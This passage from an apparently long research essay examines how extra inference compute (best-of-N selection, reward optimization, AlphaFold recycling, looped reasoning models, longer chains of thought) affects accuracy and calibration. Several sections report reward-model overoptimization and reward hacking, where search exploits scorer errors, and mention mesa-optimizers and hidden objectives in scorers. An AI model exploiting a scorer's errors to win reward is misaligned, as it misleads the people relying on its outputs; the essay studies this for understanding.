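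Suppose that a candidate's score is its true quality plus an error, and that both are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.77, so the winner's expected score is 1.77 × √2, or about 2.5. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for how much of this is real. In this case, where both averages are zero, it is

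expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

The two variances are equal here, so the winner's expected quality is half its score, or about 1.25. Selection still improves quality, but only by half as much as the scores suggest, because the rest is error.

The outcome is much worse if very large errors are more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t for any t of at least 1. Among 1,024 candidates, the largest error is typically around 1,500, while the true qualities lie roughly between −3 and 3. The candidate with the largest error therefore almost always scores highest, and its quality is little better than a random candidate's.

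| Candidates | True quality of the winner, perfect scorer | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | about 0.1 |
| 1,024 | 3.25 | 2.3 | about 0.002 |

The bound on the divergence is the same in all three columns, so limiting the divergence does not guarantee that selection helps. Khalaf and colleagues cite a similar result for training from Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), who found that a model trained against a score with heavy-tailed errors can exploit those errors even if the training penalizes KL divergence.

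How heavy the tail is for a learned likelihood depends on the network and the question. One reason to expect large errors is that the scorer was trained on ordinary hypotheses, whereas a large search turns up unusual ones. Gao and colleagues give the example of a scorer trained only on cases where longer answers were better, which may keep rewarding length well after it stops improving the answers.

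### Selecting one hypothesis or averaging over all of them

Best-of-N can also give badly wrong probabilities when the scorer makes no errors at all. Suppose that three hypotheses have posteriors of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and that they predict yes, no and no. Keeping the best hypothesis gives certainty of yes. Averaging gives yes a probability of

0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.4.

Selection has turned the less probable answer into a certain one.

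The posterior of an answer is the sum, over all hypotheses, of each hypothesis's posterior times the answer's probability under that hypothesis. Selection drops every term except one. Averaging over hypotheses drawn from the posterior keeps all the terms in the right proportions, with an error that shrinks as the number of draws grows. For the three hypotheses, the typical error is 0.12 with 16 draws and 0.015 with 1,024.

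More draws make selection worse. Sixteen draws include the first hypothesis with probability 0.9997, so best-of-16 returns yes with that probability. If the system reported 0.9997 as its forecast, the −log q penalty from the lawn example would average 4.9, compared with 0.67 for a forecast of 0.4. With 1,024 draws, the average would be about 314.

Lowering a single setting, called temperature, turns a sampler into an optimizer without any change to the networks. At temperature T, the sampler draws each hypothesis with a probability proportional to its posterior raised to the power 1/T. In the example, it draws the first hypothesis, which has the highest posterior, 40% of the time at T = 1, 47% at T = 0.5 and 90% at T = 0.1. As T approaches zero, that share approaches 100%.

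The mathematics of reward optimization contains the same transition. According to Beirami and colleagues, the best trade-off between a high score r and a small KL divergence is a distribution proportional to

q · e^(r/β),

where q is an answer's probability in a single draw and β sets the price of divergence. Suppose that q is the prior of a hypothesis and r is the logarithm of the probability that the hypothesis gives to the evidence. With β = 1, the formula is then Bayes' rule, and the result is the posterior. With β = 0.1, it counts every piece of evidence ten times. A developer who lowers β to get better-scoring answers is therefore making the system overconfident, even if every score is correct.

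A faulty scorer can also distort an average if the scores supply the weights, as in importance weighting. Suppose the scorer rates the second hypothesis at 0.45 instead of 0.3. The average then gives yes a probability of 0.4/1.15, or 0.35, instead of 0.4, while selection switches from certainty of yes to certainty of no. A small error in the scores changes the average only slightly, but a much larger error would ruin the average as well.

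### What experiments found as N grew

Selection makes more sense when a user needs one good answer, such as a program to run. Most experiments study tasks of this kind, and they show how far a learned score can guide the choice.

Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. (A reward model is a learned scorer, usually trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer.) They trained smaller scorers, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of this "gold" model's comparisons between pairs of answers. They then used the smaller scorers for best-of-N and checked the winners with the gold model.

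As N increased, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller scorer's own ratings kept rising. The researchers call this overoptimization. They described the gold score with the formula

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants fitted to each scorer (this β has nothing to do with the price of divergence above). They chose the formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Under this formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. If the peak came at 16 candidates, for example, the whole gain would be gone by about 4,200.

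Larger scorers and more training data reduced the decline in quality. A larger model for proposing answers did not increase it, although the researchers tried only two sizes. They note that independent normal errors can't explain the decline, because with such errors a higher score always means higher expected quality. They attribute it mainly to answers that differ too much from the scorer's training data.

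One limitation is that the gold model is itself a network, so these results do not include any mismatch between it and what people want. The models are also old by now. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a newer version of the setup, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion. They ask how much selection a given amount of training data can support, and find that the gain grows roughly as

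√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the permitted KL divergence. This form explained 97–99% of the variation in their measurements.

The theory treats the quality of each answer as an independent normal draw. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the scorer has no information about the rest. So the expected quality of a search's result can't exceed that of the best of those 2M answers, however hard the search optimizes, and that limit grows only as √(log M). Each extra nat of divergence therefore needs about 2.7 times as much data, and going from 16 candidates to 1,024 would need about 60 times as much. Real answers are not independent, since a scorer can learn from one answer about similar ones, but the formula still fits well.

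Drawing many more samples helps when an exact checker can identify correct answers. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers from a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for each of 128 mathematics problems. At least one answer was correct for 82.9% of the problems with 100 samples per problem, and for 98.44% with 10,000. To pick one answer without an exact checker, the researchers tried majority voting, a learned scorer and a combination of the two. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the largest improvement in any of these methods' success rates was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

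Voting can't find a correct answer that appears only once in a thousand samples. A scorer could in principle, and the samples do seem to contain sound reasoning for it to recognize. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions that reached correct final answers on easier problems and found sound reasoning in more than 90% of them. The learned scorer did not noticeably overoptimize in this experiment, but its performance stopped improving after about 100 samples.

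On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, each attempt can be checked with the project's own tests. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. For 11.3% of the problems, however, the same code could pass the tests on one run and fail on another, so repeated attempts had more chances to pass by luck. In another set of programming problems, the tests rejected known correct solutions to 35 of 122 problems. Proof checkers for formal mathematics are closer to exact, but most questions for a general predictor have no comparable checker.

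### Selecting less sharply

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain why a scorer that is accurate on average can still fail under selection. Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as probable as it was in a single draw. If the scorer's mean squared error on ordinary answers is ε², its mean squared error on the selected answers can therefore be as high as Nε², a typical error of √N · ε. With ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error can reach 0.2 for 16 candidates and 1 for 400. This is a worst case, but Huang and colleagues prove that on some problems the loss does grow at about this rate.

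The remedy limits how much more probable any answer can become, regardless of N. The algorithm calculates a threshold from the scores of a batch of answers and gives weight zero to any answer that scores below it. Every other answer gets a weight proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. The algorithm then goes through the answers, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight. After a certain point, adding more answers doesn't make the result better or worse.

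The researchers tested this on grade-school mathematics problems with a small language model and up to 8,192 candidates. The table gives the change in accuracy compared with the model's ordinary answers, with an uncertainty of about one point.

| Scorer (parameters) | Best-of-N | Limited selection |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
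| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Best-of-N seriously hurt performance only with the weakest scorer. On two harder sets of questions, the methods mostly differed by less than the uncertainty. The comparison also somewhat favoured the new method, because the researchers used its best setting in each case but did not adjust N for best-of-N.

Khalaf and colleagues study soft best-of-N, which amounts to raising the temperature. It draws one of the N candidates with probability proportional to e^(λ × score), so it chooses uniformly at random when λ is zero and approaches ordinary best-of-N as λ grows. If the candidates come from the prior and the score is a correct log-likelihood, λ = 1 approximates a draw from the posterior when N is large. Khalaf and colleagues instead choose the λ that gives the highest true quality.

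One test used a score that was correct except for the top 5% of answers, where its relation to true quality was reversed. With about 50 or more candidates, the best λ gave answers about 10% better than those from best-of-N. To find this λ, the algorithm needs a sample of answers with known true scores. Developers can get these scores for mathematics problems, or from a slower and better scorer, but it is hard to see how they would get them for forecasts about events years away.

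### Pressure toward errors without a goal

A robotics experiment separates the effect of search from any goals the networks might have learned. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept a robot's control network fixed and had it propose up to 75 short movement sequences at a time. A physics simulator predicted the result of each sequence, and a written formula scored it for safety and progress. The researchers then introduced errors into the simulator, for example by randomly shifting objects' predicted positions by about 10 centimetres. Neither the simulator nor the formula is a trained network, so the scorer could not contain a learned goal.

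The search still found the errors. In one task, placing a frying pan, the predicted reward of the chosen movements rose from 0.119 to 0.196 as N went from 5 to 75, but their reward in the correct simulator fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed the task, whereas it always did when the search used the correct simulator and enough candidates.

The search still chose unsafe movements when it was restricted to candidates that the faulty simulator predicted to be safe. On a fixed set of decisions, it made an unsafe choice 95 times with 5 candidates and 161 times with 75. The extra candidates included more movements that the simulator wrongly predicted to be safe and that also scored well on progress.

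On average, search with a faulty simulator was still better than no search. Across all 60 tasks, the robot completed 43.8% of attempts safely without search and 47.0% with 75 candidates, compared with 49.8% when the simulator was correct. The simulator's errors had a larger effect on violations, which fell only from 10.3% to 9.1%, compared with 4.5% for the correct simulator. Soft selection recovered some of the loss, but no single setting worked best for every kind of error.

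An outside search can therefore select for a scorer's errors even when no network has a goal. This is less worrying than a mesa-optimizer in some ways. The search can only return something that the first network proposes, its strength grows slowly with N, and it stops when the question is finished. If the errors are unrelated from one question to the next, they also don't push the answers in a consistent direction.

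Errors that lean in one direction are more worrying. Suppose half of all hypotheses favour outcome A and half favour B, and the evidence supports both groups equally well, with log-likelihoods in each following a standard normal distribution. If the scorer adds 0.5 to the log-likelihood of every hypothesis that favours A, best-of-16 picks A about 71% of the time and best-of-1,024 about 84%, although the correct probability is 50%. The search amplifies the bias in the same way whether it comes from a hidden objective in the scorer or from unbalanced training data.

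A small compute budget for each network doesn't limit this amplification, since the outer code can call the networks as often as a developer likes. Making the system stateless doesn't prevent it either, because the bias is in the scorer's weights and affects every question. If the system instead averages over the same hypotheses, weighting each by its scored likelihood, it gives A a probability of about 62%, and drawing more hypotheses doesn't raise this.

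## What does repeated refinement do in AlphaFold and other predictors?

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's network for predicting the shapes of proteins, uses extra compute to improve a single candidate, whereas best-of-N uses it to generate more candidates. AlphaFold 2 does this by running the whole network again on its own output. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) call this recycling in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* and report that it markedly improves accuracy. Proteins are a good test of refinement because biologists can compare the predictions with measured structures.

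### How recycling works

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. AlphaFold receives the sequence of residues and an alignment of related sequences from other species. Residues that touch in the folded protein tend to mutate together, so the alignment contains clues about which parts of the chain are close together. AlphaFold can also use known structures of related proteins as templates.

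In each pass, 48 blocks of layers first update two arrays of numbers, one representing the aligned sequences and the other representing pairs of residues. A structure module then places the residues in space, adjusting their positions eight times with the same weights (Hayduk, 2026, *The Annotated AlphaFold2*).

The network then feeds three things back to the start: the row of the alignment array that represents the protein itself, the whole pair array, and the predicted positions, which re-enter as distances between residues. It encodes the original input again on every pass and adds these three to the result. The first pass has no earlier output, so it uses zeros instead.

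AlphaFold normally makes four passes, which run 192 blocks and adjust the structure 32 times in total, without any extra weights. Jumper and colleagues describe recycling in their supplement as a generic procedure, so it isn't specific to proteins.

Training uses a random number of passes, from one to four. Gradients flow only through the last pass, which treats the output of earlier passes as fixed input. This keeps the compute needed for training low. If a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, each example takes the equivalent of 4.5 forward passes on average (2.5 for the forward passes and 2 for the backward pass). Training without recycling would take 3, and sending gradients through all four passes would take 12.

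*The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021), a commentary by another developer of protein-folding networks, explains that the network learns to produce a good structure on every pass because any pass may be the last. It adds that the same blocks have to handle both a blank start and a nearly finished structure, so they learn to improve whatever they receive.

The commentary also highlights an experiment in which Jumper and colleagues removed parts of the network. Removing the geometric attention in the structure module hardly changed accuracy as long as recycling was on, so repetition can apparently make up for the loss of a component that looked essential.

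Extra passes in parallel improved accuracy much less. The version that DeepMind entered in CASP14, a blind prediction contest in 2020, also ran the main blocks several times on different random samples of the alignment. Jumper and colleagues later found that removing this step left accuracy equal or very close and made the network eight times faster.

### Easy proteins, hard proteins and missing evidence

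To see how a structure develops, Jumper and colleagues trained a separate structure module to predict the structure after each of the 192 blocks. For the protein LmrP, the network reached the final structure within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, it rearranged large pieces of the structure many times and needed almost all the blocks.

Jumper and colleagues say that the network "searches" in the hard case, but their readout returns only one structure per block, so it can't show whether the network compares alternatives or keeps revising a single structure.

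Recycling can improve accuracy substantially. *Evaluation of AlphaFold antibody–antigen modeling with implications for improving predictive accuracy* found that accuracy rose over three recycles in predictions for 426 antibody–target pairs, with 25 predictions per pair. About half of the predictions that ended with medium or higher accuracy had been incorrect before recycling, so the extra passes corrected wrong structures as well as refining roughly correct ones.

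AlphaFold can also refine structures it did not produce. In *Improvement of protein tertiary and quaternary structure predictions using the ReFOLD refinement*, Adiyaman, Edmunds and colleagues (2023) gave it existing predictions as templates. For complexes of several chains, this improved up to 80% of AlphaFold's own predictions and up to 94% of those from other programs.

More passes can't make up for too few sequences in the alignment. Accuracy drops substantially when there are fewer than about 30. Jumper and colleagues suspect that the early blocks need the alignment to find roughly the right shape, and that later refinement depends on it much less. Some users allow up to 1,000 recycles and stop when the structure changes by less than a set tolerance. This rule detects when the network has settled, but it can settle on a wrong structure.

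### A learned energy function

A protein generally folds into the shape with the lowest free energy. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, propose that AlphaFold has learned an internal score that is similarly lowest near the correct structure. On this view, the sequence alignment leads the network to roughly the right structure, and the later layers then act as an "unrolled optimizer" that lowers the score.

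One study tested whether AlphaFold can recognize a good structure when it has no alignment. It used thousands of decoys, which are candidate structures of varying quality, for each of 133 proteins. It entered each decoy as a template, then multiplied together AlphaFold's two confidence scores for its output and the similarity between that output and the decoy.

The table compares this product with two other ways of ranking decoys: Rosetta's hand-designed energy function and DeepAccNet, a network trained to estimate how accurate a structure is. Similarity to the true structure has a maximum of 1.

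| Scorer | Rank correlation with true quality | Average similarity of the top-ranked decoy to the true structure |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | 0.925 | 0.933 |
| DeepAccNet | 0.831 | 0.917 |
| Rosetta | 0.760 | 0.901 |

AlphaFold could evaluate structures that it couldn't find itself. Its own predictions for these proteins averaged a similarity of only 0.408 when it had neither an alignment nor a template.

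This is good evidence that AlphaFold has learned a score, but weaker evidence that it optimizes that score. A network could rank decoys well without using the ranking to improve its own structures. If the later layers do descend the score, AlphaFold comes close to Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer, with an objective that concerns only the shape of the input protein.

Roney and Ovchinnikov also added a search outside the network. One copy of AlphaFold proposed structures, a second copy scored them, and gradient steps changed the first copy's input to raise the score. Without alignments, this search produced clearly better structures than three ordinary recycles for 50 of 123 proteins. In other cases, it got stuck at inaccurate structures, but their low confidence scores indicated that they might be wrong.

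The score has errors. AlphaFold was overconfident in decoys whose listed sequence closely matched the target's, so the researchers had to blank out the decoy's sequence. *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins sheds light on AlphaFold’s black box* (2025) also finds evidence of a learned energy function, but considers it unlikely to resemble the natural one except near its minima. That is enough to finish a structure that is almost right, but a search that starts far from the correct structure depends on the score where it is least reliable.

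AlphaFold's confidence is close to correct on average. Across 10,795 protein chains, Jumper and colleagues fitted the line

accuracy = 0.997 × confidence − 1.17,

with both on a scale from 0 to 100, so a confidence of 90 goes with an average accuracy of about 89. The correlation is 0.76, which means that confidence accounts for only about 58% of the variation. Verburgt, Zhang and Kihara (2025), in *AlphaFold model quality self‐assessment improvement via deep graph learning*, note that poorly modelled regions sometimes get high confidence.

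In AlphaFold 3 (2024), the main blocks still recycle, but they pass back only their internal arrays. After the last pass, a separate diffusion module places the atoms, starting from random positions and removing the noise in many small steps. Different random starts give different structures, which are ranked by a learned confidence score. Open successors such as Boltz-2 (2025) also combine recycling with diffusion. Extra recycling passes therefore improve the information that guides the sampling, and drawing more samples amounts to best-of-N selection with a learned scorer.

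### Refining the whole answer to a puzzle

The effect of repetition is easier to see in puzzles than in proteins, because researchers can control how hard a puzzle is. *More Thinking Solves Harder Problems* describes an early experiment with prefix sums. The network reads a string of zeros and ones and outputs, at each position, 1 if the number of ones so far is odd and 0 if it is even. For 1011, the output is 1101. On problems harder than those in training, a network that reused its blocks got 24.96% right at a depth of 9 blocks and 35.22% at 11. Networks with separate blocks stayed between 22% and 25% at every depth.

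The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) of 2025 applies this idea to Sudoku, mazes and the abstract grid puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmark. It has two recurrent modules, one of which updates more often than the other. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested the model's components later that year and found that the two-speed design contributed little. An ordinary transformer of similar size did nearly as well inside the same outer loop, which repeatedly refines the whole answer. That loop produced much of the gain, especially through its use in training.

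The Tiny Recursive Model drops the hierarchy. One small network keeps a current answer and a scratchpad of internal numbers. Ananda Kumar explains in *Solving Complex Reasoning Tasks By Thinking In Loops* that the network updates the scratchpad six times, then the answer once, and runs this cycle three times. With two layers per update, that makes 3 × 7 × 2 = 42 layers of sequential computation. As in AlphaFold, gradients flow only through the last cycle, so the network learns to improve whatever state the earlier cycles left.

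### Running to a fixed point

Instead of choosing a number of passes, a designer can run the loop until nothing changes. The result is a fixed point, a state z* that satisfies

z* = f(z*, x),

where x is the input and f is one pass through the network. Deep equilibrium models, introduced in 2019, define their output this way. A standard equation solver finds z*, and training gets its gradients from the equation itself, without storing the intermediate passes. Attractor Models (2026) take the same approach. In two other designs from 2026, the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model stops when its state settles, and Equilibrium Reasoners learn stable states that are meant to coincide with correct solutions.

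Whether a loop settles, and how fast, depends on how one pass changes a small error. In the simplest case, each pass multiplies the error, the state minus z*, by a constant a. If a is negative, the state overshoots z* and lands on the other side.

| a | Behaviour | Passes until 1% of the error is left | Change in the next pass, as a share of the current error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Settles quickly | 7 | 50% |
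| 0.99 | Creeps towards z* | 459 | 1% |
| −0.9 | Swings from side to side | 44 | 190% |
| 1.05 | Drifts away | Never | 5% |

The usual convergence test measures how much the state changes in one pass. If each pass multiplies the error by a = 0.99, that change is a hundredth of the remaining error, so the test can stop refinement far too early. If a = −0.9, the change is nearly twice the remaining error, so the test stops refinement late.

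Real networks have many such factors at once. In *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, Park and Rusch (2026) found a slow oscillation near the solutions of the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model and a slow spiral in HRM. They prove that the slowest component can delay the rest, with a settling time proportional to 1/(−log r), where r is the factor by which the slow component shrinks per pass.

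Removing the oscillating component from the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model's state near a solution made the network settle sooner on the same answer. Suppressing it before the answer had stabilized made performance worse. Some of the motion that delays convergence is therefore useful early on, so a designer can't just damp it throughout.

The last row of the table shows how too many passes can ruin an answer. An error that grows by 5% per pass is 2.2 times as large after 16 passes and about 131 times as large after 100. Training a network on 16 passes might never penalize this drift enough. Researchers call the resulting loss of accuracy overthinking, and the Sokoban network's slight decline beyond 16 thinking steps may be a mild case. Common remedies are to supply the original problem again on every pass and to vary training so that the network can't detect which pass it is on. AlphaFold's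 recycling does the first and partly does the second by drawing the number of passes at random.

A designer can also require each pass to multiply the distance between any two states by at most a constant below 1. The loop then has exactly one fixed point for each input and converges to it from any starting state, although that fixed point may not be the right answer.

### Different starts, different answers

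Without such a constraint, a loop can have several stable states, called attractors, and the starting point determines which one it reaches. Suppose the update is z ← tanh(2z), and a positive z means yes. From 0.1, the state goes to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64 and 0.85 and approaches 0.96. From −0.1, it approaches −0.96. If the correct answer is no, each step of the first run strengthens the wrong answer without any new evidence. A convergence test can't distinguish the two end states, because both are stable.

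lukstafi, in *The Given and the Found*, an essay bylined to the language model Claude Opus 4.7, summarizes how this plays out in Equilibrium Reasoners. Its figures are second-hand. On very hard Sudoku puzzles, with about a thousand training examples, a network of 42 separate blocks solved 2.6%. Two blocks repeated 21 times, which take the same compute per answer, solved 32.6%. A version trained with 16 iterations and run for more than a thousand solved over 99%.

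Long runs helped only after training had shaped the attractors well. On mazes, starting from random states and adding noise during training raised accuracy from 44.9% to 82.2% with the same compute. Without this shaping, the network could settle firmly on wrong answers, and choosing the best-converged of several restarts then did worse than a majority vote. More iterations also can't correct a run heading for the wrong attractor, but a restart can.

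If two explanations fit the evidence equally well, an inference network whose loop settles on one of them loses half of the posterior, even though the attractor it reached is correct. Random restarts would sometimes find the other explanation, but the share of runs that reach each attractor depends on how many starting states lead there, and that share may not match the explanation's probability. The loop can avoid this problem if its state represents the probabilities themselves and training applies the −log q penalty to them.

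Attractor Models also show that a loop may become unnecessary. According to lukstafi, the network's first guess moved closer to the fixed point during training, until developers could remove the solver with little loss. A single pass then did the kind of computation that the loop had done, so capping the number of passes would not have removed whatever target the loop had learned.

### What the refinement aims at

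The training data fix the target in each of these systems, so AlphaFold refines its prediction towards a structure from a database and HRM refines its answer towards the solution of a grid. Once the network reaches the target, further passes can't improve the prediction. As with the game-playing networks, training can't reward influence on anything outside the task. AlphaFold, which runs 192 blocks per prediction, is therefore a counterexample to the idea that looping alone gives a predictor aims in the world.

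The counterexample is narrow. Protein structures and Sudoku grids don't record the choices of anyone who plans, unlike the searches from which the chess network learned to look ahead. A wider aim would also be hard to detect in outputs made up of coordinates and digits, and these studies did not look for one. A general predictor that repeatedly refines its answers to questions about people would learn from very different data.

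Even in these narrow cases, the target is a stand-in for what users want. Jumper and colleagues describe AlphaFold's output as the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, but the protein may take a different shape in a cell. The loop appears to follow a score, learned from examples, that approximates the target. More passes make the output fit this approximation better.

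How much this matters depends on how easily someone can check the result. A few lines of code are enough to check a Sudoku grid. Checking a predicted protein structure requires measuring the real one, which can take months or years. When a looping network reaches a stable answer to a forecasting question, there may be no way to check it until the outcome is known.

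## How much accuracy does longer reasoning buy, and where does it stop helping?

A predictor limited to a single pass loses whatever accuracy longer reasoning would have added. Language models provide the best measure of this loss because developers can run the same model with different amounts of written reasoning. Comparing different models is less useful because it mixes the effect of longer reasoning with that of better training.

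Interest in longer reasoning grew quickly in late 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. Earlier that year, Snell and colleagues had studied how best to spend a fixed amount of test-time compute. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes their work as covering repeated sampling and self-correction. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) reports that smaller models can sometimes beat much larger ones when compute is matched or well allocated. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose weights anyone could download, which made it much easier for outsiders to study how such models behave.

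### The same model with more tokens

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Toby Ord compares Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with an earlier Anthropic model, which he assumes is the base model it was trained from. He splits the gain into the reasoning model's advantage when both models write the same amount and the further improvement from letting it write more.

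| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

A developer who used the same training but kept answers short would get only the gains in the first column. Those in the second column take many more tokens, because accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of tokens. On MATH, the longest chains were about 30 times as long as the base model's, or nearly five doublings, so each doubling added about 5.7 points. At that rate, going from 16,000 tokens to 32,000 would add no more than going from 1,000 to 2,000. The gains can't continue at that rate indefinitely, since accuracy can't exceed 100%, and they may end sooner. *s1* (2025), which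 tests ways of controlling reasoning length, reports 57% on a set of competition problems with about 7,300 tokens of reasoning. It also reports that its methods eventually stop improving accuracy, or fail because the model runs out of room for text.

A strict one-pass limit would probably reduce accuracy by more than these figures suggest. Even with its reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote out some working in its answers, about twice as much as the base model. The filler experiment by He and colleagues is closer to a one-pass limit, and it reduced accuracy on MATH-500 by more than 50 points.

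More recent evidence comes from much harder problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) collects 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised and that were still open in August 2026. Models must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language whose proofs a program can check. Five models each got one attempt per problem, with at most $300 of compute and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

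Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes further attempts with the same version of Astra and larger budgets. They raised the number of solved problems from two to five, at a cost of over $220,000, about 11 times the roughly $20,000 spent on the original run. Each successful attempt on the three additional problems cost more than $300, so the original limit would have cut it off. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of budget, because the researchers also varied the agent's setup and tried most problems several times. Luck also played a part. On one problem, two attempts succeeded, at $405 and $1,384, and two failed.

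By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* page (2026) listed solutions to 17 of the 68 problems, many of them from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. The list gives no budgets for those proofs, so we can't tell from them how much of the progress came from longer reasoning.

### Can more training replace longer reasoning?

If more training could raise accuracy as much as longer reasoning does, a designer could keep answers short and do the extra computation once, during training. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord estimates how the two compare from a chart that OpenAI published with o1. Using 100 times as many tokens per answer raised accuracy on competition problems from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from longer answers would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

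By the same rule, replacing a 30-fold increase in reasoning would take about 900 times as much reinforcement learning. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, looks like a better substitute. Ord cites estimates that 100 times as much training compute helps about as much as 1,000 times the compute per answer, which implies that ten times the training could replace a 30-fold increase in reasoning. But part of that training compute would normally go into a larger network, which would also have more room for search inside a single pass.

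Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, calls the evidence on reinforcement learning thin because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the chart's horizontal axes and Ord's slopes rest on few data points. The slope also depends on the training method. In one study, at much smaller scales, a newer algorithm improved more than twice as fast with added compute as a standard one. If the slope in Ord's estimate doubled, replacing a 30-fold increase in reasoning would take 30 times as much reinforcement learning instead of 900 times as much.

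The reply accepts, though, that reinforcement learning helps largely by teaching models to use longer outputs productively, and adds that this training doesn't seem to fit many more steps into each forward pass. For a designer with a fixed budget, this concession matters more than the exact exchange rate.

### Does the cost of reasoning last?

Ord and Epoch AI also disagree about the cost of running these models. Ord points out that a company pays for training once but pays for reasoning every time someone asks a question. If the best results need 30 times as many tokens, they cost about 30 times as much to deliver, and spreading the training cost over more customers doesn't change that.

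Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to reach roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell by a factor of about three in eight months, or about five in a year. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall by a factor of very roughly five to ten per year, but warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small models trained to imitate larger ones. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also finds that the price of a given benchmark result has fallen remarkably fast.

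Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that spending has risen partly because models now complete larger tasks. It therefore measures the cost of an answer as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same work. If one model completes a $100 job for $1 and its successor completes a $10,000 job for $100, the cost has risen a hundredfold but the fraction is still 1%. The essay counts only gains that require a larger fraction as inference scaling, and in its view most of the recent progress has not been of that kind.

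Ord describes the best performance available at a given time, and Epoch AI describes the cost of a fixed level of performance. Both can be right, and which one matters depends on what a predictor is for. If users need a certain level of accuracy, a tight token limit may only delay reaching it. In the FrontierMath example, the number of tokens fell by a factor of 8.6 in eight months. At that pace a 30-fold reduction would take about 13 months, though this extrapolates from two models made by one company. If the predictor has to keep up with competitors that have no token limit, it may never catch up.

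### Are the probabilities any better?

An inference network's main output is a probability, so longer reasoning might improve calibration as well as accuracy. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the predictions turn out true, and it matters at least as much as accuracy.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) asked models to answer a question and then state the probability that the answer was right, choosing from ten ranges between "almost no chance" and "almost certain". The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so a model that states 90% confidence on 100 questions and gets 70 right has an error of 0.2. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower values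 are better for both measures.

Six reasoning models were better calibrated than ordinary models built on the same base in 33 of 36 comparisons. The paper prints the same results for Qwen3's thinking mode as for a different model, QwQ, so the Qwen3 comparison is best set aside. It would otherwise have been the cleanest, because the same model can answer with or without long reasoning.

A second experiment also uses a single model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. In one condition, another language model cut R1-Distill's chains of thought down to the steps that led directly to the answer. In another, R1-Distill had to answer without any chain of thought. The table's last column is not in the paper. It gives the Brier score of a forecaster who always states the model's overall success rate.

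| Trivia questions | Reasoning kept | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | All | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.157 | 0.198 |
| TriviaQA | Direct steps only | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.179 | 0.197 |
| TriviaQA | None | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.206 | 0.211 |
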